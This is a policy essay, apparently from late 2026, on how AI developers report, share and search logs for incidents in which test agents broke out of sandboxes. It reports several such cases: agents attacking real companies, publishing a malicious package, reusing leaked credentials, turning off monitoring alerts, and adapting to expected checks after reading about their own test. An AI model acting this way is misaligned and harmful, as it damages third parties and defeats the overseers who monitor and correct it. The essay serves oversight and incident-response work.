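| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the model was not part of a high-risk system on the market | Normally up to 15 days from awareness |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 15 days from discovery |
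| New York, RAISE Act | No, because it wasn't yet in force, and probably not under the amended definitions | 72 hours |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Probably, as a control incident, though the agencies published them too late for this case | Voluntary |

None of these rules excludes the incident for being seven months old. California's rules exclude it because the harm is too small and the model didn't deceive its developer. Under the EU rules, it is unclear whether one compromised machine is serious enough and whether a test before release counts. A cautious developer would report it to the AI Office anyway, since a short report takes little effort and an unreported breach could be awkward to explain later.

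The developer also has to decide which day it became aware of the incident. Suppose an automated reviewer flags the transcript on 3 August, an employee reads it and recognises a real break-in on 10 August, and the machine's owner confirms this on 17 August. The five-day limit would expire on 8, 15 or 22 August, depending on which event counts. 10 August seems the right date to count from, because a flag that no person has read is weak evidence when there may be thousands of false alarms, and waiting for the owner's confirmation would let the developer extend its deadline by delaying contact.

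A large company also has to decide whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period, as OpenAI's May sightings of the message board showed. If the period starts only when senior staff understand the incident, poor internal communication delays the deadline, but if it starts when any employee sees the incident, the company may miss the deadline before its incident team hears of it. Lawmakers could avoid much of the argument by requiring employees to pass on suspected incidents within a day or two and starting the period when the responsible team receives them.

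### Whether any of these laws requires a search

None of them requires a developer to search old logs for incidents it doesn't know about. The deadlines all start when the developer has some form of knowledge of an incident, so a developer that never searches may never have anything to report, which its lawyers may see as an advantage.

A few duties in the laws come close to requiring a search for past incidents. Article 55 requires developers to keep track of serious incidents, which is difficult if they never look for them. The code of practice expects signatories to look for relevant information in places such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and others to report problems. These sources are mostly outside the company and don't help when a victim has noticed nothing, as with the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July.

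California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. For identifying incidents, OpenAI's framework lists automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, messages from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. It also allows for a retrospective to record lessons from an incident OpenAI already knows about, but it sets no schedule for searching older records. If OpenAI added such a schedule, California could hold the company to it under existing law.

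## Sharing incident reports between developers

Anthropic searched its old test records in July because OpenAI had publicly disclosed what its agents had done, and Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had done the same. No law required the search. Most of the other developers that had incidents this summer also learned of them from someone who had found one first.

### How one disclosure led to the next

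On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic told Irregular, a contractor both companies used, about the break-ins it had found in Irregular's tests. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website from a test that should have been offline. OpenAI hadn't known about this incident until its own disclosure led Anthropic, and then Irregular, to report what they knew.

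Irregular also notified Meta, whose model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a security flaw in an outside service during one of Irregular's tests. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

Google took much longer to go public. In May, its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* explains that in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two, Gemini searched the web for the target's name, found other companies' credentials in public code repositories, and used them. Google notified the authorities but announced nothing until 18 September, when it confirmed a report in the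 *Wall Street Journal*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Irregular had told every affected developer in late July.

| Model | When it acted | How its developer learned | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (four models) | January, and from April | Its own searches, on 24 July and in August | 30 July and 9 September |
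| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Unpublished | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Unpublished | From Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Gemini (Google) | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) in the UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | From AISI, 3 August | 4 August |

Google said it didn't need to announce the break-ins because Gemini had stopped itself each time, so its safety checks had worked. That may be a fair comment on Gemini, but Google was treating disclosure as an admission of fault. Whether or not the model stopped, other developers could have used the information to search their own logs for models that looked up a fictional target on the web and picked up strangers' passwords. In August, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer,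 so outsiders could suspect that Google had had an incident, but they couldn't learn anything from it.

### Why the UK institute noticed within days

The incident in the last row of the table was detected within days, while the comparable incidents at Irregular went unnoticed for months. UK AISI began its test on 25 July. On 28 July its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in all.

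AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would, so it had a reason to monitor outbound traffic. Anthropic and Irregular thought there was no connection to monitor. Yet traffic is much easier to judge in a test that is supposed to be offline, because any successful connection to the outside is a warning sign.

Irregular argues that incidents like these are hard to detect because a hacking test fills its logs with suspicious activity. That is true for someone reading transcripts, but AISI's team noticed outbound data, which can be detected without distinguishing permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

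AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity, whereas Irregular had taken two days to pass the news on. In one of the two actions by OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol found and reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left where anyone could read it. Delays in reporting matter because any agent that finds such a token can use it until someone cancels it.

### Whether earlier warnings would have helped

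Before July, developers had little to share, mainly because nobody had found the break-ins. If Anthropic had noticed its January incident at the time, Irregular could have closed the internet connection then, which would probably have prevented Claude's attacks from April onwards and Gemini's in May.

OpenAI could have shared a report earlier, because by late May one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. If OpenAI had warned other developers then, Anthropic might have searched its logs about eight weeks sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the April break-in and probably Gemini's, but the victims could have replaced their passwords in June. However, a report of agents getting past a package store might not have alarmed Anthropic as much as an attack on a well-known company did.

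The AISI incident is the only one that a faster warning could plausibly have stopped. Anthropic halted its own hacking tests on 23 July and had confirmed its break-ins by 24 July. On 25 July, AISI started testing Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, with live internet access. Anthropic's published timeline includes no warning to anyone else testing its models before 27 July. A warning on 24 July might have led AISI to postpone the test or to tell the agents what they could and couldn't do online. AISI considers the lack of such instructions a possible cause of the incident. But OpenAI's disclosure was already public by then and AISI still went ahead, so a second warning might not have changed its plans.

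A developer that stops its tests because of a model's behaviour should, on the same day, tell everyone else running similar tests on that model, even if it doesn't know the cause.

### Irregular's post-mortem

Irregular was the only organisation that could compare incidents across all four developers. It published its account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on a Friday in August. The post focuses on one scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular had invented the company's name and checked it for overlaps, but missed an overlap with a little-known website. The instructions gave the target's addresses inside the test network, and nearly all runs stayed there, but in a few the model targeted the real website instead. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds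 of turns.

From this, another developer would know to check the names of its own fictional targets and to read past the first part of each transcript. But the post gives no total number of incidents, no dates and no way to identify the affected version of the environment. It also includes very little about how the internet became available.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out another gap in the post, which examines only the incident with the shared name. Anthropic had also reported a malicious software package and a scan of thousands of targets, neither of which depended on a shared name. A developer that checked its tests only for shared names would miss both.

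Irregular also argued that the disclosures by different developers were "not materially separate incidents", because they had the same cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause is not the same as a single incident. He is right, since every victim needs its own warning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many as an open question. A report should give both the cause, which a developer mostly needs when planning a search, and the number of incidents, which anyone judging how much harm was done needs.

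Woodward's most serious complaint is that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record contrasts the post with AISI's report, which named the models, gave the number, nature and detection times of the incidents, and committed AISI to an independent review.

Some of the criticism is weaker. The post says that manual review is necessary but insufficient by itself, which is consistent with expanding it, although Irregular's critics see a contradiction. The Record also wrote that Irregular did not say whether the affected third parties had been notified, but the post's current text says twice that they were.

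The timing of the post is a better reason for concern. Irregular wrote in the summary that it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but further down it wrote that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second statement was the accurate one, because Google stayed silent for at least three more weeks. Irregular had good commercial reasons to let each customer speak for itself, but this meant that Irregular, which had the best view of the problem, could not describe it in full.

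### What a useful report contains

An incident report needs to describe the faulty configuration, the model's behaviour, the signs to look for and the fix, so that another developer can search their own logs for the same problem.

The configuration should include a version number and the dates of use. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an October commentary in SC Media, describes an evaluator that discovers three months later that it set up a test wrongly and needs to tell a customer whether that customer's runs used the faulty setup. The commentary proposes that every evaluation should "leave a receipt", much as software teams record which version they released, which settings applied and who approved the change. Without such receipts, an evaluator that finds a fault in its environment may be unable to tell which customers to warn.

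Useful signs of an incident are specific and rare in harmless runs. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes several from a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The agents kept repeating actions that had already succeeded, filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text, and left strings from their test in search logs, which revealed what they were working on. The Alliance advises defenders to ignore malformed commands, which agents produce all the time, and focus more on made-up text and leaked reasoning. Zvi's *What Also Happened* includes another sign from the startup Parse, which found that OpenAI's agents created almost a million web addresses to get around their very narrow internet access.

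The description of the model's behaviour is for developers that never used the faulty environment. Their models may react to an impossible task in the same way, even in a different configuration. The fix should come with a way to test it, because a developer that believes its sandbox is closed but hasn't checked is in the same position as Anthropic before July.

Here is an invented report from one developer about tests by an invented company, Larkfield:

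> From 3 to 19 March, machines in version 7 of Larkfield's test environment could connect to the internet because a firewall rule allowed all outgoing traffic. In three of the 12,400 tests we ran in it, the model failed to reach its assigned target for at least 50 actions, then scanned public addresses and logged in to a stranger's machine with a default password. It wrote that the machine was simulated. Developers can search their logs for successful connections to public addresses and for logins to machines that are not on the task's list of targets. Larkfield blocked outgoing traffic in version 8. Developers can check the fix by requesting a public web page from inside the environment and confirming that the request fails.

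A second developer that used Larkfield could start with this query on its network logs:

```sql
SELECT runs.id, connections.address, connections.time
FROM runs
JOIN connections ON connections.run_id = runs.id
WHERE runs.environment = 'Larkfield 7'
  AND connections.address_type = 'public'
  AND connections.succeeded = TRUE;
```

The query lists every run in the faulty version that reached a public address. It does not filter by date, because the first developer may have the dates wrong, as Anthropic did when it gave April as the date of its earliest break-in. A model or a person can then read the transcripts of any runs it returns.

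A broader search would drop the Larkfield condition and look in every environment for runs where the model failed to reach its target for a long time and then contacted a machine that wasn't on the list. No simple database field records that a model is stuck, so this search would require using a model to read the transcripts. This costs more, but it can find the same behaviour with a different cause.

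The report should include the number of test runs because it helps the second developer interpret a search that finds nothing. Three break-ins in 12,400 runs is about one in 4,100. If the second developer made 8,000 runs in the same environment and its model behaves similarly, it should expect about two break-ins. There would still be a 14% chance of none, so an empty result would be only mildly reassuring.

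### Testing a model on another company's incident

A detailed report can also help a developer test how its model would behave in a situation it has never faced. Anthropic used details that OpenAI had published to build its simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Only the model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked. This suggests that the test can bring out the behaviour in a model inclined to it, and it is somewhat reassuring about the released models. But in the original attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together over several days and shared a message board. The simulation was a simplified version, so it could miss behaviour that depended on the agents encouraging one another.

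Anthropic's published Mythos 5 transcript is better test material for other developers. They could have their own model continue the transcript from just before Mythos 5 decided to publish the malicious package, and count how often their model publishes it. Their model would be continuing another model's reasoning, which might make it more or less likely to stop, but the test would use the real evidence that misled Mythos 5.

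Inaccurate details can also misdirect other developers. Anthropic says it audited its records of the CyberGym test with particular care because OpenAI's incident happened during that test, but OpenAI names a related test, ExploitGym. Anthropic's search was broad enough that this made no obvious difference, but a smaller developer might have checked only the test it had heard about.

### The channels for sharing

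| Channel | Who receives the report | State in late 2026 | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Everyone | In use | OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic's search |
| Direct contact | Chosen companies | In use, mostly informal | Irregular warned the other developers within days |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Agreement in force since March 2025 | Jailbreaks, security flaws and model copying |
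| AI information sharing and analysis centre | Companies and government | Proposed | None reported in this summer's incidents |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Participating organisations | Proposed in August | None reported in this summer's incidents |
| Public incident databases | Everyone | In use | Research and statistics |

Public posts have done the most so far to spread information about incidents between developers. Anyone can read them, and they put some pressure on other developers to look for incidents of their own. OpenAI has also begun publishing anonymised summaries of cases as it notifies affected third parties. Zvi complains that the summaries contain few details and tend to appear on Friday afternoons. He also cites Axios reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic are together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Nobody will write or read that many posts, so most of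 this information will be useful to other developers only if software can search it.

Direct contact is faster, and the companies are doing more of it. OpenAI said in mid-September that it had been working with Google and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Neither company would keep the other's data. The testing could reveal how a released model behaves, but not old incidents in internal tests.

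The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, seems like the obvious place to share such reports. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026). All four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests were therefore already in the same sharing agreement. But in the published accounts of the July events, the warnings went through Irregular, which is not a member, and the Forum isn't mentioned.

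Part of the reason may be the agreement's scope. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists security flaws in models, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities of concern. Its examples of such capabilities include offensive hacking and model autonomy, so a member could probably share a break-in under that heading, but a contractor's misconfigured firewall is harder to place. Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, which usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, after the event. A warning to competitors about an incident has features of both, and there is no separate procedure for it.

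Members do use the agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says they have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and safety protocols. In April, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to train rival models on their models' output. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Information about copying is easy to share because copying costs all three companies money and embarrasses none of them. A report that a developer's own model broke into a company is harder to share because it embarrasses the developer.

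Other industries have long had information sharing and analysis centres, through which competitors such as banks warn each other about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread information about AI security threats to critical infrastructure. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the paper, which declares that some of its recommendations could bring the company business. Irregular's own experience this summer gives some support to the recommendation on sharing.

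In August, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a plan for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and reusable tests and detection rules. No single company would control the findings. Of all the proposals, SAFE comes closest to what a log search needs, because a detection rule needs little change to become a search query. But the group was still inviting ideas, and SAFE needs the large developers to report incidents.

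Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body to set safety standards, which they hope to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could require members to share incidents, but setting standards would not by itself get urgent warnings to other developers. The voluntary White House accord of September also has its six signatories meet regularly to discuss safety practice, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Regular meetings help people learn whom to call, but developers can't wait for the next meeting to report an incident.

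Public databases are the least useful channel for a developer searching its logs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* is a typical entry. Its AI-written summary describes how misconfigured tests let Claude into three organisations and classifies the harm, but includes nothing that another developer could search for. Another entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), covers the Irregular cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so anyone counting entries would count some break-ins twice.

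The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. They give one good reason to keep public channels open. In research on generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Public channels also matter for members of the public who spot an agent's traces, because they do not take part in the Frontier Model Forum.

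### Aviation's pooled flight data

Aviation is the usual model for learning from failures. Most people think of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. In 2021, Harvard's Belfer Center brought together more than 70 experts to work out what a similar board for cyber incidents would look like. People had been calling for one since 1991, with little progress on the details.

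The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched in 2007 and the non-profit MITRE runs, resembles a log search. Airlines voluntarily contribute safety reports from their crews and data recorded on ordinary flights. Analysts combine these with other sources, such as radar tracks and weather records, and search for signs of danger, including cockpit warnings that an aircraft is too close to the ground or to another aircraft. A joint team from government and industry then works on the cause, and the analysts track whether the warnings become rarer.

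A single airline might get two ground warnings a year on the approach to an airport and assume they were chance events. If 30 airlines each get two, the approach route probably needs changing. In the system's original design, each airline kept its flight data on its own server, and analysts queried those servers and combined the results. An airline can compare itself with the whole industry but can't see a competitor's figures, and the FAA agrees not to use the data to punish anyone.

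The same arithmetic applies to rare break-ins. Suppose a model attacks a real system in one run out of 10,000, and each of four developers makes 5,000 runs in the same faulty environment. The chance that a given developer has at least one incident to find is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If they send each other queries, those with no incident can still learn from the others that the environment is faulty, without anyone having to hand over a transcript.

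The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. Aircraft record standard measurements such as speed and altitude, so the same query works at every airline. AI developers store transcripts in their own formats, and much of the evidence is free text. Removing names also protects an airline much better than a developer. Dozens of airlines fly the same aircraft to the same airports, whereas a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board could only have come from OpenAI.

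Airlines rarely compete by claiming that a rival is unsafe. They also answer to a regulator that can ground them, which makes a voluntary reporting programme more attractive. AI developers have no such regulator, and an incident report can reveal how capable an unreleased model is. AI models, unlike aircraft, can also read the safety reports about them.

### Objections to sharing

Developers worry about trade secrets, and a full transcript can contain some. It may reveal an unreleased model's abilities, and competitors could train their own models on the model's reasoning. The invented report above contains no trade secrets. Anthropic described what its internal research model did without explaining how it had built the model. For cases where another developer needs a transcript, Irregular sensibly suggests agreeing in advance on the terms for sharing such evidence, so that lawyers don't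 have to start from nothing during an emergency.

Competition law is a more awkward problem because it restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, mainly on matters like prices, customers and output. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing a warning about a faulty test environment looks similar. The risk would grow if the companies used their meetings to decide together whose model to delay. They can reduce it by sharing facts and leaving each company to decide for itself how to respond. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that members' lawyers helped define what the agreement covers, which took about a year. The Forum still asked for clearer legal protection in its 2026 brief, so the lawyers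 evidently still have some concerns.

Reports could also help attackers, especially if they describe an unrepaired flaw. Developers can avoid most of this risk by warning the affected companies privately and publishing after the repair, as happened with Irregular's environment. Claude's techniques in the first three incidents were also basic, and attackers already know them. Publishing detection rules is riskier because models may read them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper describing their test and changed their plans because of a check they expected. It would be safer to publish a description of the behaviour and send the exact rules only to the people who run the searches.

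Developers shouldn't share customers' conversations with a competitor, because it would be a serious breach of trust, and they seldom need to. Most of this summer's break-ins happened in tests with no customers. When the logs do contain personal data, a developer can send the query and let the recipient run it on its own records, as the airlines did. Developers should protect victims too, because a transcript of a successful break-in may contain their passwords and files. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts for that reason.

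Free riding is the hardest of these problems to solve. A developer that doesn't report its own incidents still gets the other developers' warnings, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic paid for its search, published the results and was criticized. Google then learned about its own incidents from Irregular and said nothing publicly for about seven weeks.

As a condition of membership, a sharing body could require any member that receives a report to say within, for example, 30 days whether it searched its logs, how many runs it covered and how many incidents it found. Results from members that found nothing would also help the others estimate how common the problem is. This rule wouldn't stop a member from searching carelessly or lying, but it would at least show who hadn't searched. Companies outside the body could use its public warnings without reporting anything back,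 but the warnings would still be worth publishing, because a break-in by a non-member's model does just as much harm to its victim.

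## Whether searching past logs should be a standing duty

No law requires a developer to search old logs for incidents it doesn't know about. A standing duty would require developers to do this repeatedly, whether or not anyone had complained. The case for it depends on three claims: old logs contain incidents that nobody noticed, finding them does some good, and developers won't search enough voluntarily.

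### Whether old logs contain unnoticed incidents

This claim has the best support. Anthropic found four break-ins in its old records, and in late September OpenAI was still discovering cases from June. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He thinks the real number is probably over 80, and that about half the incidents reached an outside party.

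The claim is less certain to stay true. The 2026 searches covered a backlog of logs from a time when hardly anyone read test transcripts. Anthropic now blocks models that probe their sandbox and ends the run. If such monitoring works, next year's logs will contain fewer break-ins for a search to find.

Other developers may not have started searching their past logs, though. In Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, volunteers reported in October that agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get around registration and bot checks on websites during public benchmark runs. They did not confirm that any attempt succeeded. None of the four companies in the Mitiga count makes these models, so there are probably unsearched logs elsewhere.

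### Whether finding them does any good

Two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, and they were able to replace their stolen credentials only because Anthropic searched its past logs. Irregular also learned from that search that its test environment was open to the internet.

Many of the other incidents these searches found left little to repair. The Philadelphia police site had marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Nobody had considered the visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted. Most of the benefit to victims comes from a few serious cases, and that benefit shrinks as passwords expire and companies rebuild their servers.

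Developers also retire old models, which weakens the argument that a search helps them fix causes, because retraining a retired model is pointless. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face has been out of use since the summer. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI permanently deactivated it.

But faults in a test environment or a training method can outlast the model that exposed them. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's internal research model reached the internet by the same route, at least three months apart. A search in February could have let Anthropic close that route before the second model used it. The objection is much stronger for three-year-old logs than for logs from last winter.

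### Whether developers would search anyway

Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, says that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that caused the incident held the main record and "reviewed it only after an unrelated event prompted scrutiny". This describes Anthropic better than OpenAI, which began its investigation after an alert about its own network. But neither company had searched for old incidents without something prompting it to.

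This is nevertheless the weakest of the three claims. Once something prompted them, Anthropic and OpenAI both did far more than any law required. Anthropic ran a filter over 481 million transcripts, and OpenAI is spending about $15 million a month. A legislature writing a search duty in 2025 is unlikely to have required that much.

The evidence on either side is limited because it covers less than six months, during which journalists, lawmakers and competitors were watching. Nobody knows whether the two companies would keep searching if 2027 were uneventful. Google and Meta have confirmed the incidents that Irregular told them about, but neither appears to have published the results of its own wider search.

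Even OpenAI's expensive search may be too slow. On 28 September, Transluce told the Canadian government about crude attempts to hack the Library and Archives Canada website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. If the agents were OpenAI's, outsiders without its logs found the attempts before OpenAI did. That would be a reason to search more, but it doesn't show that a legal duty would have made the search faster.

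### What a duty would take away from other work

A check before the test would have taken much less work than a search after Anthropic's break-ins. Someone only had to request a public web page from inside the sandbox and see that it loaded. Real-time monitoring is also better for potential victims than a later search, because it can stop an attack before it harms anyone.

Searching past logs also requires some of the same people who work on preventing new incidents. Anthropic writes that its system for reviewing training environments was under strain by spring 2026, because the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them and people had to decide every flagged case. A duty to read the previous year's transcripts would have added to those reviewers' work.

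OpenAI's staff had already seen warning signs, so a failure to search past logs might not have been the problem. If a company doesn't act on what its employees find in May, it might not act on the results of a log search in August either.

These are good reasons to limit a duty, but Anthropic's experience is a good counterargument. In early April, the company began a company-wide effort to harden its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic says that "what this work missed was evaluations". The July search then found the open internet connection within a day.

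The comparison makes the search look somewhat better than it should, because the April effort was directed at other dangers, such as the theft of model weights, and may have prevented incidents that nobody can count. But the comparison does show how a search can help prevention, by revealing which safeguards a company has forgotten to build.

### Customers, small developers and false reassurance

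A duty that covered customers' conversations would raise the privacy problems that already make customers resist data retention. Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems by limiting the duty to tests, training and the developer's internal use. This narrower duty would not cover misuse by customers, but it would still cover all seven known break-in runs at Anthropic, which were tests.

Small developers would pay less for computing because they have fewer logs. At an illustrative price of $4 per long transcript, a company with 5,000 hacking runs could have a model read them all for $20,000. Staff time would be harder to spare, because even a small company needs somebody to list the logs, confirm the findings and call the victims.

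It would make more sense to base the duty to search logs on the type of test than to exempt smaller companies. Whoever commissions a hacking test of an advanced model without safeguards would have to make sure that someone searches the logs, and pay for the search. California's SB 53 offers one precedent for an exemption, since it reserves some of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its tests are. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October came from tests involving an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs. Irregular, a startup, was running the tests in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies.

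False reassurance is a harder problem, and a duty to search could make it worse. A company that must search but would rather find nothing can search narrowly. Anthropic designed its July search reasonably and in good faith, but still missed the January break-in because the transcript wasn't on the list. By the end of July, it would nonetheless have complied with a simple legal duty to search. A rule that requires developers only to search is therefore nearly worthless. It would also have to require them to report which logs the search covered and how many planted incidents it found.

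### The incentive not to look

A developer that finds an old break-in may have to notify the victim, report to a regulator and answer questions from the press. It also creates evidence that others can use in court. A developer that never looks avoids all of this unless someone else finds the incident.

OpenAI's experience since July would worry company lawyers. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company. As evidence of carelessness, they quoted OpenAI's own statement that it had run the agents without its usual classifiers. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

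On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had turned off monitoring alerts. According to The Vanguard USA, his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

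Some of what OpenAI found and published about itself is now part of the case against it, though that doesn't mean it would have been safer not to search. The suit centres on an attack that Hugging Face detected, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Staying silent might have made things worse for OpenAI. But if a developer's victims have noticed nothing, its lawyers could easily conclude that it should not search its logs.

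A small calculation shows when they would be right in purely financial terms. Let p be the chance that the logs contain an incident that a search would find, S the cost of searching and N the cost of dealing with an incident the company reports itself. Let q be the chance that someone else would find the incident, and L the cost to the company if they do. Searching pays if

S + pN < pqL.

Suppose a search costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of finding an incident, which would cost the company $10 million if it reported the incident itself and $30 million if someone else exposed it. Searching then pays only if the chance of someone else exposing the incident is above 40%. If the authorities treat self-reported incidents more leniently, so that reporting costs $5 million, the threshold drops to about 23%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the value of preventing the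 next incident, which a responsible company would count. But the example shows the two things a government can change: how much a company loses by reporting its own incidents, and how likely someone else is to expose them.

Outsiders have already made it more likely that an incident will come to light even if the developer doesn't search for it. A year ago, a developer could reasonably expect that nobody would connect strange edits on a small wiki with its agents. Now volunteers look for such traces, and evaluators tell several customers about the same fault.

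Lawyers can also lower N without any change in the law. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to conduct incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the reports. Following this common advice may make a nervous company more willing to search its logs, but it also makes the findings harder to share with other developers who could use them.

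thezvi argues that companies should end up better off for sharing more, though they deserve no credit for a disclosure that someone forced on them. US environmental regulators have tried to write the same distinction into rules.

### The EPA's audit policy

A US factory that inspects itself for pollution violations risks giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evidence for a fine. The agency's audit policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, reduces that risk. If a company finds, discloses and corrects its own violation and meets all nine of the policy's conditions, the EPA waives the entire part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness. It waives 75% of that part if the company meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system. The EPA also generally won't recommend criminal charges against a company that comes forward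 under the policy.

Leniency like this invites abuse. A company could break the rules for years and confess the week before an inspection, or save money by polluting and treat confession as a cheap way out. The conditions are designed to prevent that:

- The company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it.
- It must do so before a regulator, a whistleblower or someone suing the company would have brought the violation to light.
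- It must normally correct the violation within 60 days, repair any harm and take steps to prevent a repeat.
- It can't have had the same or a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years.
- The violation can't have caused serious actual harm or an imminent and substantial danger.

The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so a company can't profit from a violation by confessing to it.

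The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent of the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have. This is a strict starting point, which AI incident laws leave undefined. Someone at OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, and the company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. Under a similar rule for notifying victims, OpenAI would have lost its leniency. Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July, three days after it found the break-ins, which would have been well within the limit. The Hugging Face attack would not have qualified for leniency because the victim found it first.

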